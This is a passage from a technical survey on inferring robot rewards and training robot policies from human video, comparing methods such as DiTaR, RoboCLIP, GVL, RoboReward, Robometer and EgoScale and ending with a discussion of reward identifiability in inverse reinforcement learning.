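| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

VIPER and Diffusion Reward did worse here than no learned reward. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results for Diffusion Reward, even though Li and colleagues used the same learning pipeline. The task sets differ, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the result still suggests that rewards based on predicting whole images are fragile.

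The split between the two codes seems to matter. A version with one code, trained without instructions, reached 67.2 per cent on Meta-World. DiTaR's reward was also steadier when only the appearance of a video changed. On real videos, turning the camera by eight degrees shifted DiTaR's reward by 4 per cent and the other three learned rewards by 16 to 35 per cent, though the same turn shifted DiTaR's reward by 28 per cent on Meta-World. When Li and colleagues repeated frames in real videos, so that nothing happened for a while, DiTaR's reward fell by 26 per cent and VIPER's rose by 5 per cent.

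In the real-robot test, each reward model scored the same 150 demonstrations, and a policy learned from the scored recordings without trial and error. With ten trials per task, the policy trained with DiTaR's rewards succeeded 25 times out of 30, and the one trained with ReWiND's succeeded 13 times. Li and colleagues did not report the success rate of a policy that simply copied the demonstrations, so the test ranks the rewards without showing how much any of them helped.

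DiTaR's training data contain no people. Real robots account for 95 per cent of the footage, and the rest comes from Meta-World and ManiSkill. The videos show several robots, rooms and camera positions. This variety may explain part of DiTaR's advantage, because the rival models were trained only on expert videos of the test tasks. It is not yet known whether the same split would place a human hand among the things to ignore. Li and colleagues suggest adding first-person video in future work.

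### Object motion or whole images

Two other methods support the idea that object motion carries over between bodies. *X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) tracks the position and rotation of each object in one human video filmed with a depth camera. It then rebuilds the scene in simulation, where a robot earns reward for moving the objects through the same sequence of poses. On five real tasks, the resulting policies made 30 per cent more progress on average than the alternatives, which included copying the person's hand. Copying the hand worked well where a gripper could make the same movements but failed elsewhere. *X-Sim* requires a 3D scan of every object, but no one has to steer the robot.

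In *GenFlowRL*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a network to generate the path that points on an object should follow, then reward the robot for matching it. On five Meta-World tasks, the robot learned more effectively with this reward than with VIPER's or Diffusion Reward's. The researchers also scored a real arm against paths taken from human demonstrations of four tasks, including pouring and folding, and the reward rose steadily as the arm carried out each task. But the arm was replaying movements chosen to match each demonstration, and no policy learned from those scores.

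Rewards based on object motion give the robot no guidance until it touches something, because nothing moves before then. Dan et al. and Yu et al. add a separate reward for bringing the gripper to the object, while Verghese and Atkeson rely on the base policy to get it there. By contrast, whole-image rewards such as HOLD's can guide the arm well but neglect the object.

Image coordinates limit these methods too. Yu and colleagues note that points tracked in a flat image may not capture rotation out of the image plane, such as twisting off a lid. Their tracked points do work for cloth, which has no single position and rotation to follow. GraphIRL's boxes and distances would miss the twisting of a lid and most of the folding of a cloth.

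For some tasks, object motion is a very poor measure of progress. For example, a banana can turn to purée without leaving the plate. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (Mandikal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by dividing the object into finished and unfinished regions. The main part of the reward is the newly finished area divided by the area that was unfinished before. If a brush stroke raises the sauce on a slice of bread from 40 to 55 per cent of its surface, the reward is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

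A real arm practised with this reward for one and a half to three hours per task. Its policies then transformed 42 to 78 per cent of the surface, depending on the food and the task. With LIV, an extension of VIP that takes a sentence as its goal, the arm never transformed more than 17 per cent, less than random actions did on the same food. So when motion fails, using whole images may not work either, even though they contain the relevant change.

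Mandikal and colleagues chose finished area as this reward themselves instead of inferring it from demonstrations. They also programmed the individual strokes and presses, and used a general vision-language model to label the regions. Wiping a counter may belong with these tasks, because success depends more on where the coffee grounds end up than on how the towel moves. MPR also improved least on this task, though Verghese and Atkeson attributed that to an unreliable base policy.

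## Replacing labels with language

Mandikal and colleagues distinguished mashed banana from whole banana with a general vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from large collections of images and text which words go with which scenes. If a VLM can also recognise a closing drawer, a sentence describing the task can replace the grouped or labelled videos that XIRL, DVD and MPR need, and the goal photographs that HOLD and VIP use.

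Captions may also help with generalisation to new robots and settings. People describe a clip as "closing a drawer" regardless of who closes it or what the kitchen looks like, so training a network to match clips with captions should favour features that don't depend on those details. XIRL and DVD get a similar effect by grouping videos by task, but there is far more captioned video than any laboratory could sort.

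An experiment in *Large Reward Models* gives this view some support. Fine-tuning a VLM on recordings of robots, people and simulators only raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was complete from 69.2 to 69.4 per cent. RoboJev's fine-tuning brought no gain on new robots either. However, 69 per cent is a modest score on a yes-or-no question, and training did help with partial progress, where the average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

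### Matching an attempt to a sentence or a clip

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, in *RoboCLIP* (2023), built a reward from a network trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, with descriptions in words. The network turns clips and sentences into embeddings in a shared space, where a clip lies close to a sentence that describes it. It had trained on no robot video, and the researchers did not train it any further. The robot's reward at step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps is

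$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & t<T\\ z_d\cdot z_v & t=T\end{cases}$$

where $z_v$ is the embedding of the whole attempt and $z_d$ is the embedding of the task description, which can be a sentence or a video. With embeddings of only two numbers, a description at (1, 0) would give 0.9 to an attempt at (0.9, 0.2) and 0.1 to an attempt at (0.1, 0.9).

Given only a sentence describing each task, a simulated arm learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. It earned more than twice the true reward of two standard IRL methods, even though those methods received a demonstration and the exact positions of the robot and objects. However, they were weak baselines because they normally need many demonstrations. The wording also had to suit the simulator's graphics, so the researchers described the door task as "robot closing black box".

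Tests with human video were small. The only real human demonstration was a phone video of someone opening a fridge, which specified a door-opening task. Animated clips of a hand specified two other tasks. The robot again did better than the IRL methods, but on harder tasks, when rewards came from sentences or from clips recorded outside the simulator, the arm sometimes reached the object without completing the task. Training on one robot demonstration then fixed this. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best policy from each run, which a user without a true reward could not do.

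A video conveys style as well as the goal. In a simulated kitchen, one robot demonstration included a needless wrist twirl, and the trained policy copied it. Such copying would be a handicap if the demonstrator were a person whose hand moves differently from a gripper. Combining two or four demonstrations worked worse than using one, probably because an average of embeddings, such as XIRL's goal embedding, may not correspond to any successful attempt.

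### Asking for a percentage

A larger VLM can answer questions, so a robot's programmer can ask it how much of the task is done. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro an instruction and 30 frames of a robot's attempt, and asks for a completion percentage for each frame. The model produces the percentages one at a time, each based on all the frames and its earlier answers, which helps keep them consistent.

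This fails when the frames are in order, because the model tends to return steadily rising numbers for every video. A gripper that misses the drawer may still get 10, 20, 30, up to 100. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely on frame order during its original training, so they shuffle the frames to make it score each one by its content. They keep the first frame in place as an anchor because a video of a drawer closing, played backwards, looks like a drawer opening. Huang and colleagues later shuffled RynnValue's training frames for a similar reason.

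To test GVL, the researchers took 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets and checked whether the percentages rose in the true order of the frames. The correlation between the percentages and the frame order was high for most recordings and generally higher than for LIV, which was trained on human video specifically to produce such scores. Adding other shuffled videos with their correct percentages to the prompt improved the results, even when those videos showed people. GVL could also filter datasets, detect successes and weight recorded actions for training a policy.

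TOPReward also needs no training. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it queries a frozen VLM on whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. They caution that a frozen model's score reflects general associations rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and often needs rescaling or a threshold before a robot can learn from it. They add that methods that need the whole video, such as GVL, are harder to use while the robot is still acting.

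### Grading whole attempts

The leading reward models of 2026 are VLMs fine-tuned on robot recordings. The model in *RoboReward* gives each attempt a single grade from 1 (nothing relevant to the instruction has changed) to 5 (the result meets every requirement). In simulation, policies improved much less with a reward model trained only on success and failure than with one trained on a five-point or continuous scale. *RoboReward* uses the five-point scale because it worked about as well as the continuous one and is easier for people to apply consistently.

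The training set has 45,072 examples, and none of them shows a person. About 7,300 come from RoboArena, where people wrote instructions for robots and scored the attempts, many of which failed. The rest come from successful episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets from many laboratories. To get examples with lower grades, the researchers had language models write other instructions for the same videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, shows partial progress on an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf and no progress on an instruction to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short.

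The model needed these artificial failures to benefit from robot training. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter version was off by 0.85 grades on average with them and by 1.45 without them, while the same VLM with no robot training was off by 1.03. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the procedure that generated the artificial failures also produced many of the test examples, though people checked them.

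The test used instructions that did not appear in training, but every dataset in the test had also supplied training examples, so it measures generalisation to new tasks and not to new robots. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67 grades, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for this purpose. The general models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

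### Comparing attempts

*Robometer* presents a model that estimates progress at every frame and also learns to predict which of two attempts better carries out an instruction. In a successful demonstration, frame $t$ of $T$ gets the progress label $t/T$. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and then fall. But a failed attempt can still be used in a comparison, because it is clearly worse than a successful one with the same instruction.

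If $q$ is the model's probability that the first attempt is better, the comparison adds $-\ln q$ to the training loss when the first is better and $-\ln(1-q)$ when the second is. With $q=0.9$, these losses are 0.11 and 2.30. The researchers create more pairs by matching an instruction with an attempt at a different task, or by playing part of a successful video backwards.

The training set contains about 1.06 million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The researchers tested the model in six new scenes at three institutions, with six kinds of body, three of which were missing from the training set. The table shows how closely each reward followed elapsed time in successful attempts, and how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A perfect score is 1 in both columns.

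| Reward model | Follows time in successes | Ranks attempts by quality |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, full training set | 0.94 | 0.64 |

GVL did much worse here than in its own tests, which used a different VLM and a slightly different correlation. Ranking was harder than following time for every model, and it matters more when training a robot because most of the robot's attempts fail. When Robometer was trained only on progress labels, its ranking score was about 0.3. Adding comparisons raised it to just over 0.5, and adding recordings of failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The score was highest, at 0.87, for the SO-101 arm, which was not in the training set, so an unfamiliar body did not in itself prevent the model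 from ranking well.

### Effects on policy learning

*RoboReward* used its larger model to improve a real robot arm's policy on two tasks it had not seen in training. Success rose from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. When a person judged the attempts instead, the policy reached 75 and 90 per cent. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model specialised for robotics, judged them, it reached 10 and 45 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

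In *Robometer*, a Franka arm practised moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table for at most 45 minutes. Its success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer's reward, compared with 55 per cent using the smaller version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting toy corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent and RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the arm had picked up the wrong object, and that grade also ended the attempt early. On the unfamiliar SO-101 arm, policies that learned from a mixture of good and poor recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative.

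*Large Reward Models*, by another team, reports smaller effects. A simulated robot started with a success rate of 55.6 per cent and, in separate runs, ended at 51.1 per cent after practising with TOPReward, 53.4 with RoboReward, 57.4 with Robometer and 58.9 with the team's own progress model. The simulator's true reward only brought it to 60.7 per cent, so there was little room for improvement. The team also trained only one policy with each reward, and they asked for a new score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward was trained to grade whole attempts.

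The same paper shows what the extra training adds to a VLM on real robots. For each task, the team collected 60 attempts, scored them, and trained the policy to copy the better ones. The success rates, in per cent over 60 trials, were:

| Task | Starting policy | Scores from the untrained VLM | Scores from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 38 | 45 | 57 |
| Stack can on cube | 43 | 32 | 55 |
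| Open drawer | 47 | 18 | 62 |
| Pull tissue from box | 8 | 95 | 88 |

The untrained VLM was slightly better at the tissue task but made the policy much worse at opening a drawer. Training seems to have made the scores more reliable across tasks, though not better on every task.

Accuracy on recordings may predict policy success better for these models than it did for XIRL, DVD and HOLD. In simulation, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model's grades and the success of policies trained with it. But it compared versions of one model at different stages of training, and the correlation may be weaker across models of different designs.

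### Where the task information went

Users of these models do not have to sort videos, because other people have already supplied the task information. RoboCLIP depends on the descriptions in HowTo100M. RoboReward and Robometer depend on an instruction for every recording, and on people or software marking which attempts failed. *Robometer* also used a manual check of ten recordings from each data source to find when the task was finished, because operators often kept recording afterwards. HOLD-C and VIP needed none of this in training, but the extra labelling lets a user specify a new task in one sentence.

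Zhang and colleagues note that a language description can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks with many steps. When Robometer scored a robot following the instruction to make coffee, its progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell. With a more detailed instruction that included steps such as inserting the pod and closing the lid, the estimate rose steadily. A user who wants a reliable reward for a long task may therefore have to write out the steps a video would have shown.

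A sentence also states the goal, which XIRL has to infer from what people do. If a user types "close the drawer", the model only has to recognise progress towards that goal. RoboCLIP is closer to IRL when its input is instead a video, such as a clip of someone opening a fridge.

### Whether human video still adds anything

The newer models use little human video in their reward training:

| Reward model | Video used to train it | Share showing people |
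|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | HowTo100M | All |
| GVL, TOPReward | That of the underlying VLM | Unknown |
| Large Reward Models | 24 datasets | 2 datasets; share of clips not reported |
| Robometer | 1.06 million recordings | 3.5 to 6.9 per cent |
| RoboReward | 45,072 robot examples | None |

Robometer's lower figure counts only EPIC-Kitchens, and the higher one also counts every recording in four datasets that mix people and robots. Robometer used EPIC-Kitchens for comparisons but not for progress labels, because the dataset's descriptions and end points were too unreliable.

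Neither *Robometer* nor *Large Reward Models* reports a version trained without the human video, so neither directly measures how much the video contributes. *Robometer* does mention an early experiment in which training on EPIC-Kitchens alone helped the model predict rewards for robots, while training on EgoDex's tabletop footage did not. The paper suggests that the varied, cluttered kitchens made the difference, but gives no figures.

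Indirect evidence suggests that human video adds little at this stage. Robometer tracked time in successful attempts almost as well when trained only on RoboReward's robot data as when trained on the full set (0.93 against 0.94). The gap in ranking was larger (0.55 against 0.64), but the full set also had over 20 times as many recordings. Failed attempts, which are rare in human video, probably account for most of this gap, because training on the full set without them gave about the same score as training on RoboReward's data alone. TimeRewarder also gained little from human clips once it had 100 robot videos.

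Human video may matter more during the VLM's original, general training. When *Robometer* replaced the VLM with a large network that had not had this training, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The original training data probably included many images and videos of people handling objects, but these experiments cannot separate their effect from that of everything else the VLM learned.

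## Training the robot's policy on human video without inferring a reward

Human video may be more useful for training a robot's policy than for training its reward. A robot that learns to close a drawer from a reward still has to find the right movements by trial and error, and someone has to reopen the drawer after every attempt. Video of a person closing a drawer already shows one set of movements that works. If software can convert those movements into something like robot commands, a policy can learn them directly.

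The strongest argument for this approach is scale. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Researchers already train single VLAs on recordings of many different robots, and they can treat a person as one more body in the mixture. If the mixture is varied enough, the model may learn what the bodies have in common, as XIRL did on a small scale with its sticks and gripper. Researchers would then not have to design a separate method for relating hands to grippers.

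Imitation also avoids several problems with inferred rewards. The instruction specifies the task, so there is no need to infer what the person wanted or how close they were to finishing. The robot can't exploit errors in a learned reward, because it isn't maximising one. Video also provides much more detailed training targets than a single score. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses targets of up to 3,456 numbers, which describe the next 32 steps of both hands.

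### Tracked hands and latent actions

One way to get actions from video is to track the hands. Software estimates how the head-mounted camera moved, locates the joints of each hand, and works out where the hand goes relative to its current position. Turning the head then doesn't count as moving the hand. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ego4WAM*, treat each hand as a gripper with two fingers:

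$$p=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{thumb}}+p_{\text{index}}\right),\qquad g=\|p_{\text{thumb}}-p_{\text{index}}\|$$

Here $p$ is the gripper's position, halfway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and $g$ is how far the gripper is open. If the fingertips go from 8 cm to 2 cm apart around a drawer handle, the gripper closes by 6 cm.

This approach can start from ordinary footage, but the policy trains on estimated actions, usually with a description of the task, so it doesn't learn from unlabelled video. It also discards a lot of footage. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and had about 1,850 left after cutting it into clips and removing those with unusable images or tracking.

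The alternative is to let a network invent its own action labels, known as latent actions. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) describes a pair of networks that do this. In simplified form, an inverse model $q$ summarises the change between two frames in a short code $z_t$, and a forward model $f$ uses the code to predict the later frame:

$$z_t=q(x_t,x_{t+1}),\qquad \hat{x}_{t+1}=f(x_t,z_t)$$

The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so it mainly records what changed, such as a hand moving forward. A policy can learn to predict these codes. In *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (2026), a VLM predicts four codes from the current image and an instruction. The codes are not motor commands, so robot recordings are still needed to translate them. *LAPT-Scale* (2026), for example, trains the model on human video, then adapts it to the target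 robot.

Only latent-action methods use video with no labels, and only in the step that learns codes for changes in the video. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* lists at least ten such methods, nearly all of which use SSv2 or Ego4D. Their weakness is that a code can capture any change, including camera movement or a passing shadow. Some remedies for this reintroduce labels. *ConLA* (2026) takes action categories from the clips' instructions, and *CLAP* (2026) matches the codes from human video to recorded robot actions.

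Sun and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained a world-action model, which predicts future images as well as movements, to predict human video before it learned any actions. After the model trained on 15,000 hours of human video without action labels, its success rate on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, rose from 3.2 to 9.5 per cent. Training on 12,000 hours with estimated hand actions, plus about 90 hours of robot data, raised it only to 6.4 per cent. The model also takes instructions, so the video without action labels probably still had task descriptions.

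Letting the policy use the predicted images brought the rate to 14.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged 22.5 per cent on the same tasks. On those requiring precision, it averaged only 4.0 per cent, while Sun and colleagues' best model reached 22.3 per cent.

### A person as one more body

Most of the evidence about scale comes from tracked hands. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started with π0.5, a VLA that had already trained on many robots. They filmed about 14 hours of people doing four household tasks, each with something new that the robot recordings lacked. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of this video and robot recordings of the most similar task. The scores, in per cent, were:

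| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy spice rack | The test kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy dresser | The test home | 25 | 50 |
| Clear table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
| Pack eggs | Sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

The gains from human video depended on the model's earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had trained on different fractions of the robot tasks and scenes. With none or a quarter of them, human video did not help. On the dresser task, it did not help even with half of them, and may have worsened performance. With three quarters or more, it helped substantially, and most when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. The internal representations of human and robot recordings also overlapped more in these more broadly trained models.

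Kareer and colleagues say they did not explicitly align the human and robot data. This is true of the training method, but the data were already similar. The people repeated each task in short episodes and kept their hands in view, much as operators do when recording a robot. For the two tidying tasks, the researchers filmed in the home where they later tested the robot. The human video contained no gripper commands, because it is hard to estimate how far a hand is open while it holds something, so the robot learned those only from robot data.

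Human video was nearly as useful as recordings of the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing the table, the target robot's data gave a score of 65 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for human data. The 25 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent in the main experiment, so the training mixture or scoring presumably differed. Data from another type of robot arm also helped on this task, but less than the target robot's data did. Transfer from a person to a robot may therefore resemble transfer between two robots.

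### Twenty thousand hours

Kareer and colleagues' result depends on varied robot data, which is expensive. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the human data, training a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes, including homes, shops and factories. Software estimated the movements of the wrists and fingers, then converted the finger movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. They then fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. Four tasks had 100 demonstrations each and the fifth had 20.

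They found that the model's error in predicting human movements in unseen videos followed a simple formula:

$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D$$

The paper defines $D$ as hours of training video, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. With that unit, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. Over the same range, the robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off.

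The fit is very close, but it is based on only five dataset sizes and describes how well the model predicts human hands. The link to robot performance comes from the same five models, each fine-tuned on robot data.

Zheng and colleagues left aligned human-robot data out of this scaling experiment and added it in a separate stage, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of 344 tabletop tasks. The cameras were in the same positions for humans and robots, and the people wore motion-capture gloves. This stage mattered most when demonstrations of the final task were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matching human demonstrations, the robot folded a shirt successfully 88 per cent of the time. It unscrewed three kinds of bottle with 55 per cent success, using the same amount of data for each. Models trained without either the large human dataset or the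 aligned stage failed.

The training on human video also carried over to a robot with a three-fingered hand. Success on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without that training, although the aligned stage also included recordings of this robot.

### What more video improves

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of human video better than most studies. They kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed while increasing the human data from about 18 to 1,850 hours, or from 1 to 100 per cent of their collection. They tested both a VLA and a world-action model, measuring how well each predicted robot movements in unseen recordings.

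With the extra video, the error in wrist position fell by about 19 to 20 per cent on real robot recordings and 10 to 15 per cent on simulated ones. The errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently, so the robot mainly learned where to move its hand. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture small movements, and because human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

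After fine-tuning, the VLA's success rate in a simulated kitchen was 38.3 per cent with the smallest amount of human video and 43.8 per cent with the largest, which was a hundred times greater. The world-action model's rate rose from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent. These gains are small for such a large increase in video. Each amounts to about 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 trials, which could be chance for either model alone, though both models improved.

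*EgoScale* reports much larger gains and found that the robot performed worse when finger movements were left out of the human training. The results do not necessarily conflict. *EgoStudy* used up to about 1,850 hours, whereas *EgoScale* used over 20,000, and Zheng and colleagues found that their models overfitted when trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours. Finger labels may also be useful even if adding more hours of them brings little improvement. But *EgoScale* did not separately measure how well its models predicted a robot's finger movements, so it does not show that scale solves the problem Yuan and colleagues found.

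Clips of complete actions worked better for training than uncut recordings, and detailed captions worked better than just a verb and a noun. Training only on EgoDex gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-position error of training on a similar amount of video from several sources. But when Sun and colleagues expanded their data from 500 tasks to 6,000, the robot's scores on precise tasks fell. They recommend covering common tasks well before adding many rare ones.

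### Describing movement in words

Yuan and colleagues' fingertip result raises the question of whether human video should teach exact movements. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) uses coarser descriptions, with software summarising each second of hand or robot movement in a phrase such as "move forward 3 cm, rotate clockwise 14 degrees, and close gripper". For some examples, another model explains why the movement suits the situation. During training, the VLA learns to produce this text while a smaller network learns the exact robot commands. Only the smaller network generates output when the robot is working, so the text causes no delay.

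Zha and colleagues tested the policies on 14 simulated tasks without training them in the simulator. Adding human data raised the success rate from 7.2 to 16.4 per cent without explanations, and from 18.4 to 38.3 per cent with them. Policies trained on the same human and robot data without explanations, but using two standard ways of encoding movements as non-linguistic tokens, had success rates of only 1.6 and 2.7 per cent. The way a method represents movement can therefore matter as much as the amount of video it uses.

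On a real robot whose arm spacing and cameras differed from those in the training data, the full method completed an average of 80 per cent of the steps across five tasks. The researchers built some of the correspondence between people and robots into the descriptions, using similar camera-based directions and the same vocabulary for both, instead of having a separate aligned stage. They acknowledge that rounding and one-second summaries may be too coarse for fast movements with a lot of contact.

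### How much matching is still necessary

In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human video needs to match the robot's task and setting, using three robots in several laboratories. For each task, they combined a fixed set of robot demonstrations with matched human video and with more varied video of the same task recorded elsewhere. Neither eight hours of varied video alone nor the matched video alone improved performance significantly. But when they used two hours of matched video, adding two hours of varied video helped, and adding eight hours helped more. Human video made one robot worse at bagging groceries, possibly because its body forced it to do the task differently from the people.

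Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEgo*, found that an aligned stage helped much more in familiar conditions than in new ones. They compared a VLA trained only on robots with two that also used about 1,080 hours of first-person video. One of these mixed all the data together. The other trained on the first-person video, then on about 20 hours of matching human and robot recordings, then on robot data. The numbers of successes in 70 real-robot trials were:

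| Training | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 30 | 16 |
| Direct mixing | 32 | 29 |
| Aligned stage in between | 45 | 30 |

Direct mixing gave almost all the benefit in changed conditions. The aligned stage's advantage in familiar conditions may come partly from the order of training, since that version finished with robot data alone. Direct mixing also lowered a world-action model's combined success rate from 28.6 to 20.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains from training on human video first, which suggests that the order matters for these models too.

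Sun and colleagues also reduced the number of robot demonstrations for folding a cloth. With 100 robot demonstrations and 500 matched human ones, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time in familiar conditions. With 20 robot demonstrations and the same human ones, it fell short of that rate. After training on many tasks, it reached 80 per cent with 20 robot demonstrations. That training used mostly human video, but also about 90 hours of robot data.

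*HumanEgo* (2026) reports an exception. When recording time was fixed at 30 minutes, a policy trained only on human video succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for one trained only on robot demonstrations. Replacing a quarter of the human video with robot data lowered the rate to 90 per cent. The method uses a representation designed not to depend on the body performing the task, and the short videos appear to show the robot's own task. It therefore needs no robot demonstrations in that setting, though it still needs relevant human demonstrations.

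These results indicate that diversity reduces the need for matching but does not eliminate it. None of the methods needs the frame-by-frame pairs that RLV used. A few hours of aligned recordings can be enough, and *EgoScale* did not need them when it had 100 robot demonstrations of most tasks. But with only one or a few demonstrations, the model still needs other information about how human movements correspond to the robot's.

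### Generating the matching videos

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids filming matched pairs by generating human videos from existing robot recordings. A VLM describes the task and how the objects change, and an image model turns the recording's first frame into a scene with human hands. A video model then generates a person doing the task, and a VLM checks that the video shows the right task and looks physically plausible. The process produced 74,200 pairs of human videos and robot recordings, covering 8,600 tasks and more than 45 kinds of robot.

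The policy receives a human video as its instruction, predicts what the robot's camera should see next, and infers the actions that would produce those images. On familiar tasks, it could often predict the next images from the robot's recent movements without using the human video. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train it to predict four later stretches of the robot's video, which are harder to predict without information about how the task will proceed.

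On seven simulated tasks with no robot demonstrations in training, the policy succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the best alternative, which received written instructions. Zero-WAM also trained on additional robot recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairs. The test instructions were generated videos too, apparently made from recordings of a robot doing the test tasks, although the policy had not trained on those recordings.

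On a real robot, Zero-WAM led by 16 successes to 13 in 30 trials of putting objects in containers, 10 to 3 at moving three objects in order, and 5 to 0 at inserting table legs. The trials used new combinations within these three types of task, and the policy had trained on 252 pairs for the same robot.

Generating pairs makes matching easy, but every pair starts with a robot recording, whereas learning from internet video starts with human video. The method therefore can't add a task that no robot has done. Real human video contributes mainly through what the image and video generators have already learned.

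### Why keep a reward

All these policies learn to predict what a demonstrator did next. Their training error is lowest when they copy the demonstrator exactly, including any pauses, so training does not push them towards a faster or more reliable method. With a reward for closing the drawer, a robot can practise and find movements that suit its own gripper. This may matter most for fingertip movements and wrist rotation, where Yuan and colleagues found that more human video did not consistently help. During practice, the robot learns from its own contact with the object instead of from an estimate of the demonstrator's contact.

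A reward can also detect failure. If a gripper misses the handle, a policy trained by imitation may continue with the next movement as though it had succeeded. The prediction error in *EgoScale* is useful for comparing models before they run, but it can't detect a failure like this or score a new attempt, because calculating it requires a recording of the correct movement.

Reinforcement learning does not solve these problems if its reward only measures imitation. Zha and colleagues used it to improve their VLA's descriptions of movement, with a reward based on how closely each description matched a demonstration. Success in simulation rose, but an exact copy of the demonstration still earned the highest reward. They suggest that future work use feedback on the task itself.

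Real robots improved substantially when they practised with the motion prediction reward or with Robometer's reward. But such practice usually starts from a policy that sometimes succeeds, and human video can help provide that policy. The reward can come from sources other than human video, such as a model trained only on robot recordings or a human judge. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping a reward than for inferring one from human video.

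## Whether behaviour in one body can fix a reward for another

A reward inferred from people helps a robot only if it still leads to the right behaviour in the robot's body. Theorems about IRL assume much better data than video provides, including the demonstrator's dynamics and the probability of every action in every state. Even with that data, one demonstrator in one environment usually leaves many rewards possible, and some of them lead to the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change.

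### Many rewards for one behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. They proved that anyone can assign whatever value they like to each state and still find exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same formula:

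$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the transition distribution, $\lambda$ is the weight of the randomness bonus, and $v$ is the freely chosen value function.

Suppose that a person facing an open drawer pushes it 90 per cent of the time and waits 10 per cent of the time. A push always closes the drawer, waiting leaves it open, and nothing reopens it. Once it is closed, the person pushes and waits equally often. With $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a value of 0 for the open drawer, the formula gives these rewards:

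| Value chosen for the closed drawer | Pushing the open drawer | Waiting while it is open | Each step once it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 10 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| −10 | 8.9 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

The first row describes someone who simply prefers pushing to waiting. The second describes someone who dislikes pushing but wants the drawer closed, and the third someone who enjoys pushing enough to put up with a closed drawer. All three push 90 per cent of the time, so they cannot be distinguished using footage from this kitchen, however much there is.

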